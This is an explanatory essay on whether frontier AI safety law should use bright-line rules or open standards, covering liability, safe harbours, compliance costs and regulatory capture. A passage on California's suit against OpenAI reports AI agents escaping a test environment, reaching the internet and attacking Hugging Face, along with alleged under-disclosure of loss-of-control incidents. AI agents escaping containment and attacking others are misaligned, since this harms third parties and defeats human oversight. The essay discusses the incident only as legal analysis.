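# Why AI developers might prefer bright-line safety rules to open standards

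## What is the difference between a bright-line rule and an open standard?

In AI safety law, a bright-line rule specifies in advance what a company must do, such as keep below a numerical limit or file a report by a deadline. An open standard sets a general duty, such as reasonable care, and leaves a court or regulator to decide after the event what that duty required. Legal theorists have long discussed the choice between the two. It now matters in practice to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, because the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have begun to regulate their work. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses much the same choice, using the terms rule-based and principle-based regulation.

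Speeding is the usual textbook example. A legislature can address the same hazard with a bright-line rule, "do not drive above 55 miles an hour", or an open standard, "do not drive unreasonably fast". A driver needs only a speedometer to follow the rule, but following the standard means guessing what speed a police officer, and later perhaps a jury, will consider unreasonable for that road in that weather.

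In the 1990s, Montana had an open standard for speed that required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions". The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) shows how it worked in practice. In March 1996, a patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour, in daylight, on a dry road with almost no traffic, and gave him a ticket. The officer thought 85 was too fast for a narrow road with hills, curves and occasional frost heaves, but offered no opinion on what speed would have been acceptable. Two juries convicted Stanko. On appeal, the judges asked the state's attorney general how fast someone could drive a sound car on a dry, quiet interstate on a clear day and be sure of obeying the law. He replied that it depended and that he could not give a number. About 190 officers patrolled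 Montana's roads, each using their own judgement to apply the statute, without specific guidelines. The court struck down the speed provision as unconstitutionally vague and reversed the conviction.

The ruling was limited to criminal punishment for speed alone. The court left the state free to prosecute careless or reckless driving, offences that also depend on someone's judgement after the event. Civil negligence law has always held people to an open standard, that of reasonable care. Still, the case shows that people subject to an open standard lack a definite answer in advance about whether their conduct is allowed.

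### When the law gets its content

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) bases its economic analysis on when a law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while adjudicators give an open standard its content afterwards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), a shorter restatement, uses water pollution as an example. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. An open standard might forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

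A law's level of detail is separate from whether it is a rule or a standard, although people often confuse the two. A single limit of 55 on every road is a rule with almost no detail. A schedule of limits by road type, weather, vehicle weight and time of day is also a rule, but a very detailed one. A jury applying "unreasonably fast" might weigh all of those circumstances, or it might just ask whether the driver was going much faster than everyone else. Kaplow points out that tax codes and many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce when applying an open standard, and that nobody commissions extensive expert studies for an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes. Open standards allow adjudicators to consider everything relevant, but in practice they often don't because they have limited time and money.

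Someone who argues that frontier AI models are too complicated for fixed rules still has to show that a court would handle the complications better after the fact than a regulator would in advance.

### What each form costs

Kaplow starts with drafting, where an open standard takes less work than a bright-line rule. To list hazardous substances, a government must first find out which substances are dangerous and in what quantities. It can forbid "hazardous" releases before doing that research.

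Once the law is in force, the open standard becomes more expensive to apply than the bright-line rule. A factory manager facing a list can look up a chemical. Under the general prohibition, the manager may have to pay for a study of the chemical and then for a lawyer's prediction of how a court would interpret it. If a dispute follows, the court has to repeat much of that work. People who can easily find out what the law requires are also more likely to comply, and less likely to give up harmless activities out of caution. Kaplow adds that rules can keep this advantage even when courts apply the open standard with great refinement, because refinements that nobody could predict have no effect on what anyone did.

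The government pays the extra drafting cost once, while the savings recur every time someone has to decide how to act or judge what another person did. So a rule pays for itself when

*number of decisions × saving per decision > extra cost of writing the rule.*

Kaplow gives the disposal of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids as examples of conduct that suits rules, because thousands of small businesses face the same question and few could answer it themselves. An open standard suits rarely used substances, since most of the situations a drafter might provide for will never come up.

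Few companies develop frontier AI, but that doesn't settle whether a bright-line rule would be cheaper overall than an open standard, because the stakes in each decision are so large. In an invented example, a rule costs $5 million more to write than a standard, and five developers each make four major releases a year. If the rule saved $500 per release, it would break even after 10,000 releases, which would take 500 years. But $500 is far too low for a company deciding whether it may lawfully release a frontier model. If each release would otherwise require $500,000 of legal and expert work on the meaning of reasonable care, the rule would break even after ten releases, or about six months.

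Kaplow warns against judging how often a law applies by the number of lawsuits, since a clear rule may guide many people who never go to court. Major releases are few, but a developer also handles security incidents, runs tests and changes safeguards, and some of that work is routine enough to suit a rule. The decision to release a model with an ability that no earlier model had is much closer to a one-off.

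Rules also need updating as circumstances change. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to be worth installing one year and cheap enough the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from installing it is right in the first year but has to be amended in the second, while a duty to take every precaution worth its cost needs no amendment. This is probably the best economic argument for open standards in AI, where testing methods go out of date quickly.

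Kaplow partly answers the objection that rules adapt more slowly than open standards. Regulators do revise rules, and tax and environmental law hardly change more slowly than negligence law. Under an open standard, the law can shift without announcement, which makes it harder to predict. Kaplow also says precedent partly converts an open standard into a rule, because later parties can rely on what a court has decided. Until a court decides, parties have no such guidance, and the court may learn less from one case than a study commissioned at the start would have revealed.

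An open standard becomes clear mainly through court decisions, which could be very slow with only a handful of developers. Few companies means few disputes, and many disputes settle before a court decides anything. Having so few developers also weakens the case for drafting a rule. A regulator can fill some of the gap by publishing its own interpretation of the standard, but it then has to do much of the work that the standard was supposed to postpone.

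### Where a fixed line goes wrong

When lawmakers set a rule in advance, it will usually fit some cases badly. A rule is over-inclusive when it forbids harmless conduct and under-inclusive when it permits harmful conduct. The 55 mph speed limit is both, because it forbids driving 60 on a straight, empty road at noon and permits driving 55 in thick fog.

Korobkin describes a town that bans noise above 100 decibels after ten at night. Someone can lawfully play a stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a neighbour who is trying to sleep, even if shutting the window would be no trouble. The limit may even make matters worse if people treat 99 as the volume to aim for. As an example of an over-inclusive rule, Korobkin imagines one that makes every manufacturer of a product install a particular safety device. Even a company whose design already removes the danger must pay for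 the device.

A bright-line rule can cover harmless cases and miss harmful ones. For example, a ban on leaving any litter in a park covers scraps that would rot harmlessly, but carrying them home is little trouble. For frontier AI, the two kinds of error may differ greatly in severity. An unnecessary test costs a developer money and causes some delay, whereas a dangerous model that falls just outside a rule could do serious harm. Compute thresholds bring a model under a law according to the number of operations used to train it. They could miss a dangerous model because, as Schuett and colleagues put it, compute is only a proxy for capability and capability only a proxy for risk.

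Open standards avoid the problem only if people apply them correctly. A judge or jury can mistakenly punish safe conduct or excuse dangerous conduct. Korobkin notes that an appeal court will spot a misapplied rule more easily than a misapplied standard, since a rule gives it a fixed test to check the facts against.

### Laws between the two poles

Few laws are purely rules or purely standards. Korobkin treats the two forms as the ends of a spectrum and shows how a law can move along it. If judges keep excusing drivers who had a good reason to exceed 65 mph, the speed limit gradually becomes a duty to drive reasonably. Precedent can move a law in the other direction. Suppose the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" flats, and a court holds that a flat without heating fails the test. Once later courts treat that decision as binding, the general duty includes a specific rule that flats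 must have heating.

Montana's old speed law was somewhat more specific than a pure open standard. It listed factors that drivers had to consider, including traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the width of the road and the view ahead. The Montana Supreme Court objected that nobody had specified how much weight each factor carried. By 1999 the 'top speed on the state's interstates was 75 miles an hour, according to the Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*. Support for fixed limits had grown after 265 people died on Montana's roads in 1997, the worst total since the early 1980s, though one bad year proves little about whether a rule works better than a standard. A later text of the Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* combines the two. It sets numerical maximums, allows drivers an extra 10 miles an hour to overtake on two-lane roads, and still requires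 drivers below those maximums to go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent".

A safe harbour, which comes up often in debates about AI law, combines a bright-line rule with an open standard. It protects a company from liability if it meets listed conditions. For example, a law against driving unreasonably fast might add that nobody who stays below 45 on a dry road in daylight can be in breach. A driver doing 40 in those conditions would then be protected, whatever a jury might think. A driver doing 50 would be judged under the open standard, and might or might not be in breach.

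A rebuttable presumption gives weaker protection than a safe harbour because the law treats a company as compliant only until someone proves otherwise. The driver at 40 would be presumed compliant, but a prosecutor could still win by proving that children were crossing the road at the time. Either device is only as certain as its conditions. If the safe harbour covers only drivers who keep their cars "in proper repair", much of the uncertainty returns.

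"Standard" can also mean a technical standard, which is a specification published by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A technical standard may be highly specific or quite vague. If a statute requires companies to follow a particular version of a document with measurable requirements, it has in effect adopted a detailed rule. If the statute only requires them to take the document into account, or the document only requires them to manage risks "appropriately", companies' obligations remain open-ended. Expectations about what courts will do also matter. Kaplow observes that if everyone knows a court will probably rely on a certain government study of dangerous substances, the effect is almost the same as a rule that incorporates the study. A technical standard that judges routinely used to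 measure reasonable care would work the same way, even if no statute mentioned it.

### The two forms in an AI law

A requirement that developers report a serious safety incident to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it would be a bright-line rule. Compliance with the deadline would be easy to check, but the drafters would still have to define "serious" and "discovered", and loose definitions would lead to disputes over those words instead of the deadline. A duty to take reasonable care to prevent a model from causing catastrophic harm would be an open standard. The developer would have to decide for itself which tests to run and how much remaining risk to accept, and might learn only in court whether it had judged correctly.

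A developer has reason to like a fixed requirement, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, because it can comply at a known cost and be confident that it has complied. That confidence is valuable to the developer even if the requirement has little to do with danger. The public needs evidence about whether the model is safe, and a fixed requirement supplies it only if lawmakers chose the right thing to require. Prompt incident reports might well serve both sides, but a fixed test that every model passes would serve the developer and give the public little evidence. An open standard such as reasonable care gives a company some reason to look for hazards that no legislator thought to list, but outsiders may not see what it found until something has gone wrong and somebody sues. For some requirements, then, a developer's preference may conflict with the public's need for evidence.

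## How does uncertainty about liability change what a developer wants?

Tort law lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully harmed them, and negligence is its most general claim. Someone suing an AI developer for negligence would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their loss. How much the developer would give up for a bright-line rule depends on how much it loses from not knowing what counts as "reasonable care".

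The uncertainty about liability may be narrower than it sounds. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that when an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts likewise to ask whether AI companies used well-established safety techniques, not whether they should have built the model at all. But courts have little settled practice to consult. Ball notes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims even over ordinary software, because it is hard to say what a careful software developer does.

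### Too much care or too little

One might expect a company in this position to play safe and spend more than a court would ask. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that it may spend either too much or too little. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, an earlier working paper, use the example of a railway whose sparks can set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway profits from running more trains and from spending less on spark arresters, and both raise the risk of fire. Call the level of risk x, the railway's benefit from it B(x) and the expected fire damage L(x). If F(x) is the chance that a court finds that level of risk unreasonable and makes the railway pay, the railway's expected payoff is

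*B(x) − F(x) × L(x).*

The best level of risk for society, s, is the one where a little more risk would bring the railway exactly as much as it cost the neighbours. Starting from s, a little more risk changes the railway's own payoff by

*[1 − F(s)] × L′(s) − F′(s) × L(s),*

where L′ is the rate at which the damage grows with risk and F′ the rate at which the chance of liability grows. If the result is positive, the railway gains by taking more risk than is best for society. If it is negative, the railway gains by taking less. The part before the minus sign is the added damage that the railway can expect to escape paying for, since a court might let it off. The part after the minus sign is the cost of making liability more likely. That cost can be large, because a railway that loses in court owes the whole of the damage and not only the added part.

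Calfee and Craswell show that a company may take too much or too little care even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction. Too little care is most likely when the best level of care would bring the risk almost to zero, which may well be true of catastrophic risks from AI. A company that dislikes risk will lean towards more care. The effect also depends heavily on how courts calculate compensation. If a company has to pay only for the extra harm its carelessness caused, it has no reason to take too much care, and uncertainty can only make it less careful.

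### A worked example

Suppose a developer faces a 20% chance that its model will cause serious harm, whatever it spends on safety, and that a court that finds it liable will award the victims $1 billion. The developer can spend $60 million, $100 million, $140 million or $180 million. Spending more makes it easier to persuade a court that it took reasonable care. Its expected cost is

*safety spending + 20% × chance of liability after harm × $1 billion.*

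The table gives invented figures for fairly predictable courts, where a careful developer can be confident of winning, and for courts that are hard to predict.

| Safety spending | Chance of liability, predictable courts | Expected cost, predictable courts | Chance of liability, unpredictable courts | Expected cost, unpredictable courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60m | 90% | $240m | 60% | $180m |
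| $100m | 50% | $200m | 50% | $200m |
| $140m | 15% | **$170m** | 42% | $224m |
| $180m | 5% | $190m | 35% | $250m |
| Cheapest choice | | spend $140m | | spend $60m |

If courts are predictable, raising safety spending from $100 million to $140 million cuts the expected award by $70 million, so the extra $40 million is worth spending. If courts are unpredictable, the same increase cuts the expected award by only $16 million, and the developer does better to spend just $60 million on safety and accept the risk of liability.

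The example leaves out the main purpose of safety work, preventing harm. If spending $100 million instead of $60 million cut the chance of harm from 20% to 15%, and spending more cut it no further, the developer facing unpredictable courts would spend $100 million, at an expected cost of $175 million. Uncertainty about how courts will rule matters most for precautions that do little to reduce the developer's own risk of an accident.

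Now suppose lawmakers replace the open standard with a rule that requires $100 million of specified safety work and fully protects any developer that does it, so victims lose their claim to compensation. The developer prefers the rule either way, because its total cost falls by $70 million if courts are predictable and by $80 million if they are not. But the rule lowers safety spending from $140 million to $100 million where courts are predictable, and raises it from $60 million to $100 million where they are unpredictable. A developer's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence of whether the rule will make it more careful.

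Lawmakers could require more safety work in return for protection from liability. If courts are predictable, a developer's expected cost under the open standard is $170 million, so it would accept a protected rule costing up to that amount. A rule requiring $150 million of safety work would save it an expected $20 million and still raise its safety spending by $10 million.

Companies seem willing to accept less favourable rules in exchange for clear ones. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, are not surprised that large, well-advised corporations do this and lobby agencies to clarify vague standards. They argue that greater uncertainty raises the chance that a regulator will disapprove of a company's compliance effort, and that the company can recover little of the loss by adjusting its effort. They qualify this somewhat in their 2017 summary of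 the paper, where they write that legal uncertainty harms companies when regulators are more likely to pursue worse violations, but that its effect in general depends on where the uncertainty comes from and how enforcement works.

### Why the protection matters more than the rule

The developer saves nothing if the $100 million rule is only a minimum and gives no protection from lawsuits. With predictable courts, it would still spend $140 million and have an expected cost of $170 million. With unpredictable courts, the rule would make it spend $100 million instead of $60 million, which would raise its expected cost by $20 million to $200 million.

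American tort law usually treats safety regulations as minimums of this kind. A driver doing a lawful 55 in thick fog can still be negligent. Compliance is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can decide that the situation called for more. Breaking a safety rule, however, can be enough in many states to prove carelessness. A bright-line rule without legal protection for compliance can therefore make it easier for plaintiffs to win against a company that breaks it, while a company that follows it can still be sued.

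Legislators can decide whether federal approval of a product protects its maker from claims under state law. Two US Supreme Court decisions about products approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) show the difference this makes. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked state-law claims over a heart catheter because Congress had expressly barred states from adding to the federal requirements for such devices. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient keep an award against a drug company even though the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. Congress had written no equivalent bar for prescription drugs.

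Partial protection also benefits a developer. If proof of compliance halved the chance of liability for a developer spending $100 million, from 50% to 25%, its expected cost would be $150 million, less than it would pay under the open standard with either kind of court. A rebuttable presumption might work roughly like this, and so might a detailed rule that a company can only cite in its defence, as auditors do with accounting rules when investors sue. A developer's gain depends more on the strength of the protection than on the detail of the rule, which is a reason to read developers' requests for clear rules alongside their requests for protection.

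### Hindsight, insurance and awards too large to pay

Jurors judge a developer's precautions already knowing that something went wrong. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 with a story about a city deciding whether to guard against a flood. Three-quarters of the participants who judged the risk in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions. Most of those who were told that a flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not taking them.

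Hindsight bias makes protection more valuable, but it could either raise or lower safety spending. If jurors ask for somewhat more care than they should, a developer can spend more to satisfy them. But if they would blame it 90% of the time whatever it had done, extra spending would not help it in court. In the worked example, it would then spend $60 million and face a total expected cost of $240 million, so a protected rule costing $100 million would save it $140 million. It would still have reason to pay for work that prevented accidents, because that would be almost its only way to avoid an award.

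Insurance can provide some of the certainty that a rule would. The developer pays a known premium, and the insurer pays any damages up to an agreed limit. Insurers can also require particular precautions, which turns part of an open standard into privately written rules. But if the premium does not vary with the developer's care, the developer has less reason to be careful.

Insurers may be unwilling to cover the largest risks at any price. Anthropic stated in a November 2026 filing for its share offering that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), part of a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five frontier developers. Ball suggests that collective insurance with federal support, like the nuclear power industry's,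 may eventually be the solution.

A company also cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the developer in the example could pay only $300 million of the $1 billion award before going bankrupt. With predictable courts, it would cut its safety spending from $140 million to $60 million, and its expected cost would be $114 million. The protected $100 million rule would then save it $14 million instead of $70 million. With unpredictable courts, its expected cost from spending $60 million would be $96 million, which is less than the cost of the rule, so it would prefer the open standard.

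The largest developers could probably survive a $1 billion award, but no company could pay for the damage of a severe pandemic. Developers are therefore likely to want legal certainty most for harms that are expensive but survivable. For catastrophes, Ball thinks liability gives companies only a weak reason to take precautions, because the costs are so extreme that managers tend to avoid thinking about them.

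### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to contain in a research environment reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers interference with rights that a community shares, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Florida's June lawsuit against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, by contrast, included negligence and product liability claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety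 Concerns* (2026).

Neither of the laws Bonta cites lists the precautions a company must take when it tests AI agents. A court has about as much to decide after the fact when it applies "unfair" or "nuisance" as when it applies "reasonable care". A developer that worried only about negligence would therefore underestimate its exposure to open standards.

Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Hindsight bias could make that claim easier to believe than it should be. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that evidence, if he can prove it, does not depend on hindsight. He accuses the company of breaking its internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. Xinhua reports that,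 according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The comparison with other labs might help OpenAI if a court judges the company by common industry practice, but courts can also find a whole industry careless.

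The amount at stake is as hard to predict as the verdict. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled, which could produce a far larger figure. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and is seeking court orders that would change how the company operates. Complying with those orders could cost more than the penalties, and insurance would not cover much of that cost.

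A safe harbour could protect a developer from an unfair competition claim. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the state's Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted, but that a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. So a statute that merely required a fixed set of tests would not shield a developer that ran them from such a claim, but a statute that declared those tests sufficient probably would.

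The allegation about internal policies may also affect what developers are willing to write down. A company that publishes ambitious safety commitments gives a future plaintiff something specific to measure it against. Under an open standard, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less, even if its engineers intend to do just as much.

### Liability as a spur and as a brake

Weil's case for liability starts from the disagreement over how dangerous AI is. Regulators who write rules in advance must first estimate the risk, and their requirements may turn out far too loose or far too strict. Liability doesn't require agreement about the risk, because the developer pays according to the harm that occurs. Weil also stresses that liability helps bystanders, such as a stranger whose identity an AI agent steals, who can't put pressure on a developer by taking their business elsewhere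 as customers can.

The argument is weaker for negligence than for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Weil prefers strict liability for this reason, and helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, that moves toward it. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. Under current law, the victims might have to identify a specific precaution the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

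Strict liability would also remove most of the uncertainty about what care a court will require, because the developer would be liable however careful it had been. In the worked example, though, it would cost the developer $260 million, compared with $100 million under the protected rule. A developer that wanted only a predictable legal test could support either, so one that supports the protected rule and opposes strict liability is mainly trying to limit what it pays.

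Ball fears that expansive liability could halt innovation in software. Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media all developed with some limit on lawsuits, and software companies have mostly avoided liability through the contracts their customers accept. These examples suggest that the limits helped, but they can't show how much, because they leave out industries such as carmaking that grew despite decades of lawsuits. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, companies will still invest heavily after paying for the harm they cause. Neither measures how liability has changed what AI developers spend or build.

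Ball considers the absence of liability the riskiest position for developers, because judges can extend tort law without a new statute. One compromise Ball proposes is for companies or a standards body to set best practices, and for those who meet them to be protected from liability. A start-up with a better method could ignore the best practices and rely on its insurance. This would leave some room for invention, but Ball warns that courts have gradually weakened limits on liability before, so even a carefully drafted safe harbour might not give developers lasting certainty.

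## Do detailed rules favour the largest developers?

Protection from lawsuits would help any developer that qualified for it. A law can also help a company by costing its rivals more, and critics of the largest AI developers often suspect that detailed rules do this. A company with a big legal department can work through a long list of requirements that might overwhelm a start-up.

### What it costs to comply

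A law might require developers to test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer would first have to learn what the law requires, by paying lawyers to work out which models and tests it covers. It would then have to run the tests and fix any problems they reveal. It would also have to prove that it had done so, by keeping records, paying an auditor and answering the regulator's questions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) separates the cost of learning what the EU's AI Act requires from the cost of doing it, as a company may need legal experts to understand the law and then engineers to build compliance into its system.

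The wording of a law mainly affects how much a company spends on learning what the law requires and proving that it complied. A short bright-line rule, like Kaplow's list of banned chemicals, is easy to learn, but one that runs to hundreds of pages may be harder to learn than a general duty. Proving compliance is cheap if the rule depends on a simple fact, such as the date of a report, and expensive if the company has to document every step or defend its judgement. The cost of the safety work itself depends more on how much safety the law requires than on its wording.

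Many of these costs don't grow with the size of the company. Reading a statute takes a start-up as long as it takes Google, and testing a model costs about the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. The table shows how a hypothetical fixed cost of $5 million a year would affect companies of different sizes, with and without an exemption for those earning less than $500 million.

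| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $65 billion | 0.008% | 0.008% |

The largest revenue figure is roughly Anthropic's annualised revenue as of August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). Without an exemption, the smallest company pays a share of its revenue 1,300 times as large as the largest company's. The exemption fully protects the two smaller companies, but the company earning $600 million still pays a share more than 100 times the largest company's. That company may well be a more serious competitor to the leaders than any start-up.

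Exemptions of this kind are common. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard way to decide who must comply with what, and notes that they often spare some companies from burdensome compliance to encourage innovation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both regulate frontier models, use the same compute threshold and define a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A company that trains a model above the compute threshold is already spending heavily on computing, so the $50 million company in the table is unlikely to be affected.

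There are few official estimates of what frontier AI laws cost. In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report large training runs and computing clusters, and estimated that this would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. If it covered 15, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or about $67,000 at $200 an hour. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, when prompted to act as compliance officers facing that rule and some new Californian privacy provisions, consistently predicted much higher figures. But the models' figures were also guesses, and nobody checked either set against what companies actually spent.

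Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, also used language models to estimate that a bill on automated decisions in ordinary business would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. For the EU's AI Act, *Red Teaming AI Policy* repeats estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, 17% would be $170 million. But *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 study for the 17% figure, and legislators added the Act's duties for general-purpose models after that study, so its estimate doesn't include the cost of those duties.

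On these estimates, the paperwork looks far too cheap to keep a well-funded rival out of frontier development, but they leave out the cost of delay. Waiting three months for approval could cost a developer far more than writing any report, and would hurt a company with one model more than a company with ten.

### Open duties can favour large companies too

A large company can also spread the cost of legal advice about "reasonable care" over more revenue, and can better afford to fight a test case. Its own practices may even become the standard courts apply, since Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, and the largest developers will have established many of them.

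The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some evidence on this question. It consists largely of open duties, such as limiting the personal data a company processes, and regulators began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied its effect on the vendors that websites hire to place advertisements, host content and measure traffic. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, through a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

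A week after enforcement began, sites were using about 15% fewer vendors, and three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline. To see which vendors lost out, Johnson and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares:

*HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².*

Four companies with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market give a concentration index of 3,000. If the smallest closed and the others kept their existing customers, the index would rise to about 3,580. If every company lost the same proportion of its customers, it would stay at 3,000. For web vendors the index rose 17%, from 146 to 171, so the smaller vendors lost a larger share of their business than the larger ones did.

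Google and Facebook accounted for the increase. When a site had used Google's advertising platform alongside a competitor and then dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Concentration among the other vendors fell slightly.

The vendors' own compliance costs may have contributed little to the rise in concentration, because the websites chose which vendors to drop. Concentration rose by similar amounts at sites with and without a privacy tool for notices and consent, which suggests that visitors' choices did not drive the change. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a site might keep a large vendor because its product is better, or because it seems less likely to get the site into legal trouble. A hospital unsure what an open duty requires might likewise buy its AI model from the best-known developer.

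By the end of 2018 overall concentration was back to its earlier level, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. The later figures are hard to interpret because the use of vendors had been growing before the law and the researchers had no clean control group. Regulators also imposed few fines in 2018, and the data do not include prices. The study makes it hard to blame detailed rules alone for favouring large companies, but it doesn't compare the GDPR with a more detailed privacy law, so it can't show which kind of law favours them more.

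### Why a company might want to be regulated

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and that regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not. Stigler thought that an established industry would usually prefer limits on new competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to this kind of capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

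James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained in 1975 why polluters might prefer direct controls to a pollution tax. Suppose each factory in an industry sells 100 units at $10, which just covers its costs. To reduce pollution, the government limits each factory to 80 units. The lower supply raises the price to $12, and making fewer units raises the cost per unit to $10.50, so each factory makes a profit of $120. A cartel would raise profits in the same way, by restricting output. If the government instead achieved the same cut with a tax of, say, $6 a unit, each factory would keep only $6 from each sale and lose $360, and the losses would continue until some factories closed. The profit from the limit lasts only if the law also keeps new factories out.

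Strict liability resembles the tax, because the developer pays for any remaining harm, and a protected rule resembles the direct control. But the comparison is loose, since most proposed AI safety rules don't limit how much a developer can sell. An enforced slowdown in development would resemble the direct control more closely.

A company may welcome a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. If a rule adds $1 to a large company's cost per unit and $3 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $2, the large company gains $1 on every sale. A fixed compliance cost instead works mainly by discouraging companies from entering the market. It would have to be far larger than current estimates to discourage anyone who can already pay for frontier training.

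### When only the company knows its costs

Regulators rarely know what a safety measure would cost each company. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) examines how this affects the choice between a rule and a standard. In the model, a regulator using a standard can watch what companies do before setting a requirement for all of them, but a company that guessed the requirement wrong has to pay to adjust.

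In one of their examples, scaled up to millions of dollars, a safety measure is worth $50 million to the public for each company that adopts it. The measure costs $10 million at some companies and $100 million at others, and the regulator has no idea how many are in each group. The average expected cost is $55 million, so a regulator writing a rule would not require the measure. Under an open standard, a company with low costs guesses that others have low costs too, expects a strict requirement and adopts the measure early. The regulator then counts the adopters and requires the measure of everyone if more than 55% of companies have adopted it. If adjusting later costs $5 million, the standard leaves society about $7.6 million better off per company, on average.

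This works because no company is big enough to affect what the regulator concludes. A single large company would know that the regulator was watching it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the measure is cheap for that company, but adding it later would cost an extra $45 million. A rule announced in advance would require the measure, for an expected gain of $22 million. Under an open standard, the company can leave the measure out at first. Even if its costs are low, adding the measure later would cost $55 million for a benefit of $50 million, so the regulator would not require it. Similarly, a frontier developer might train a model without a safeguard and then argue that adding one would mean training it again from scratch.

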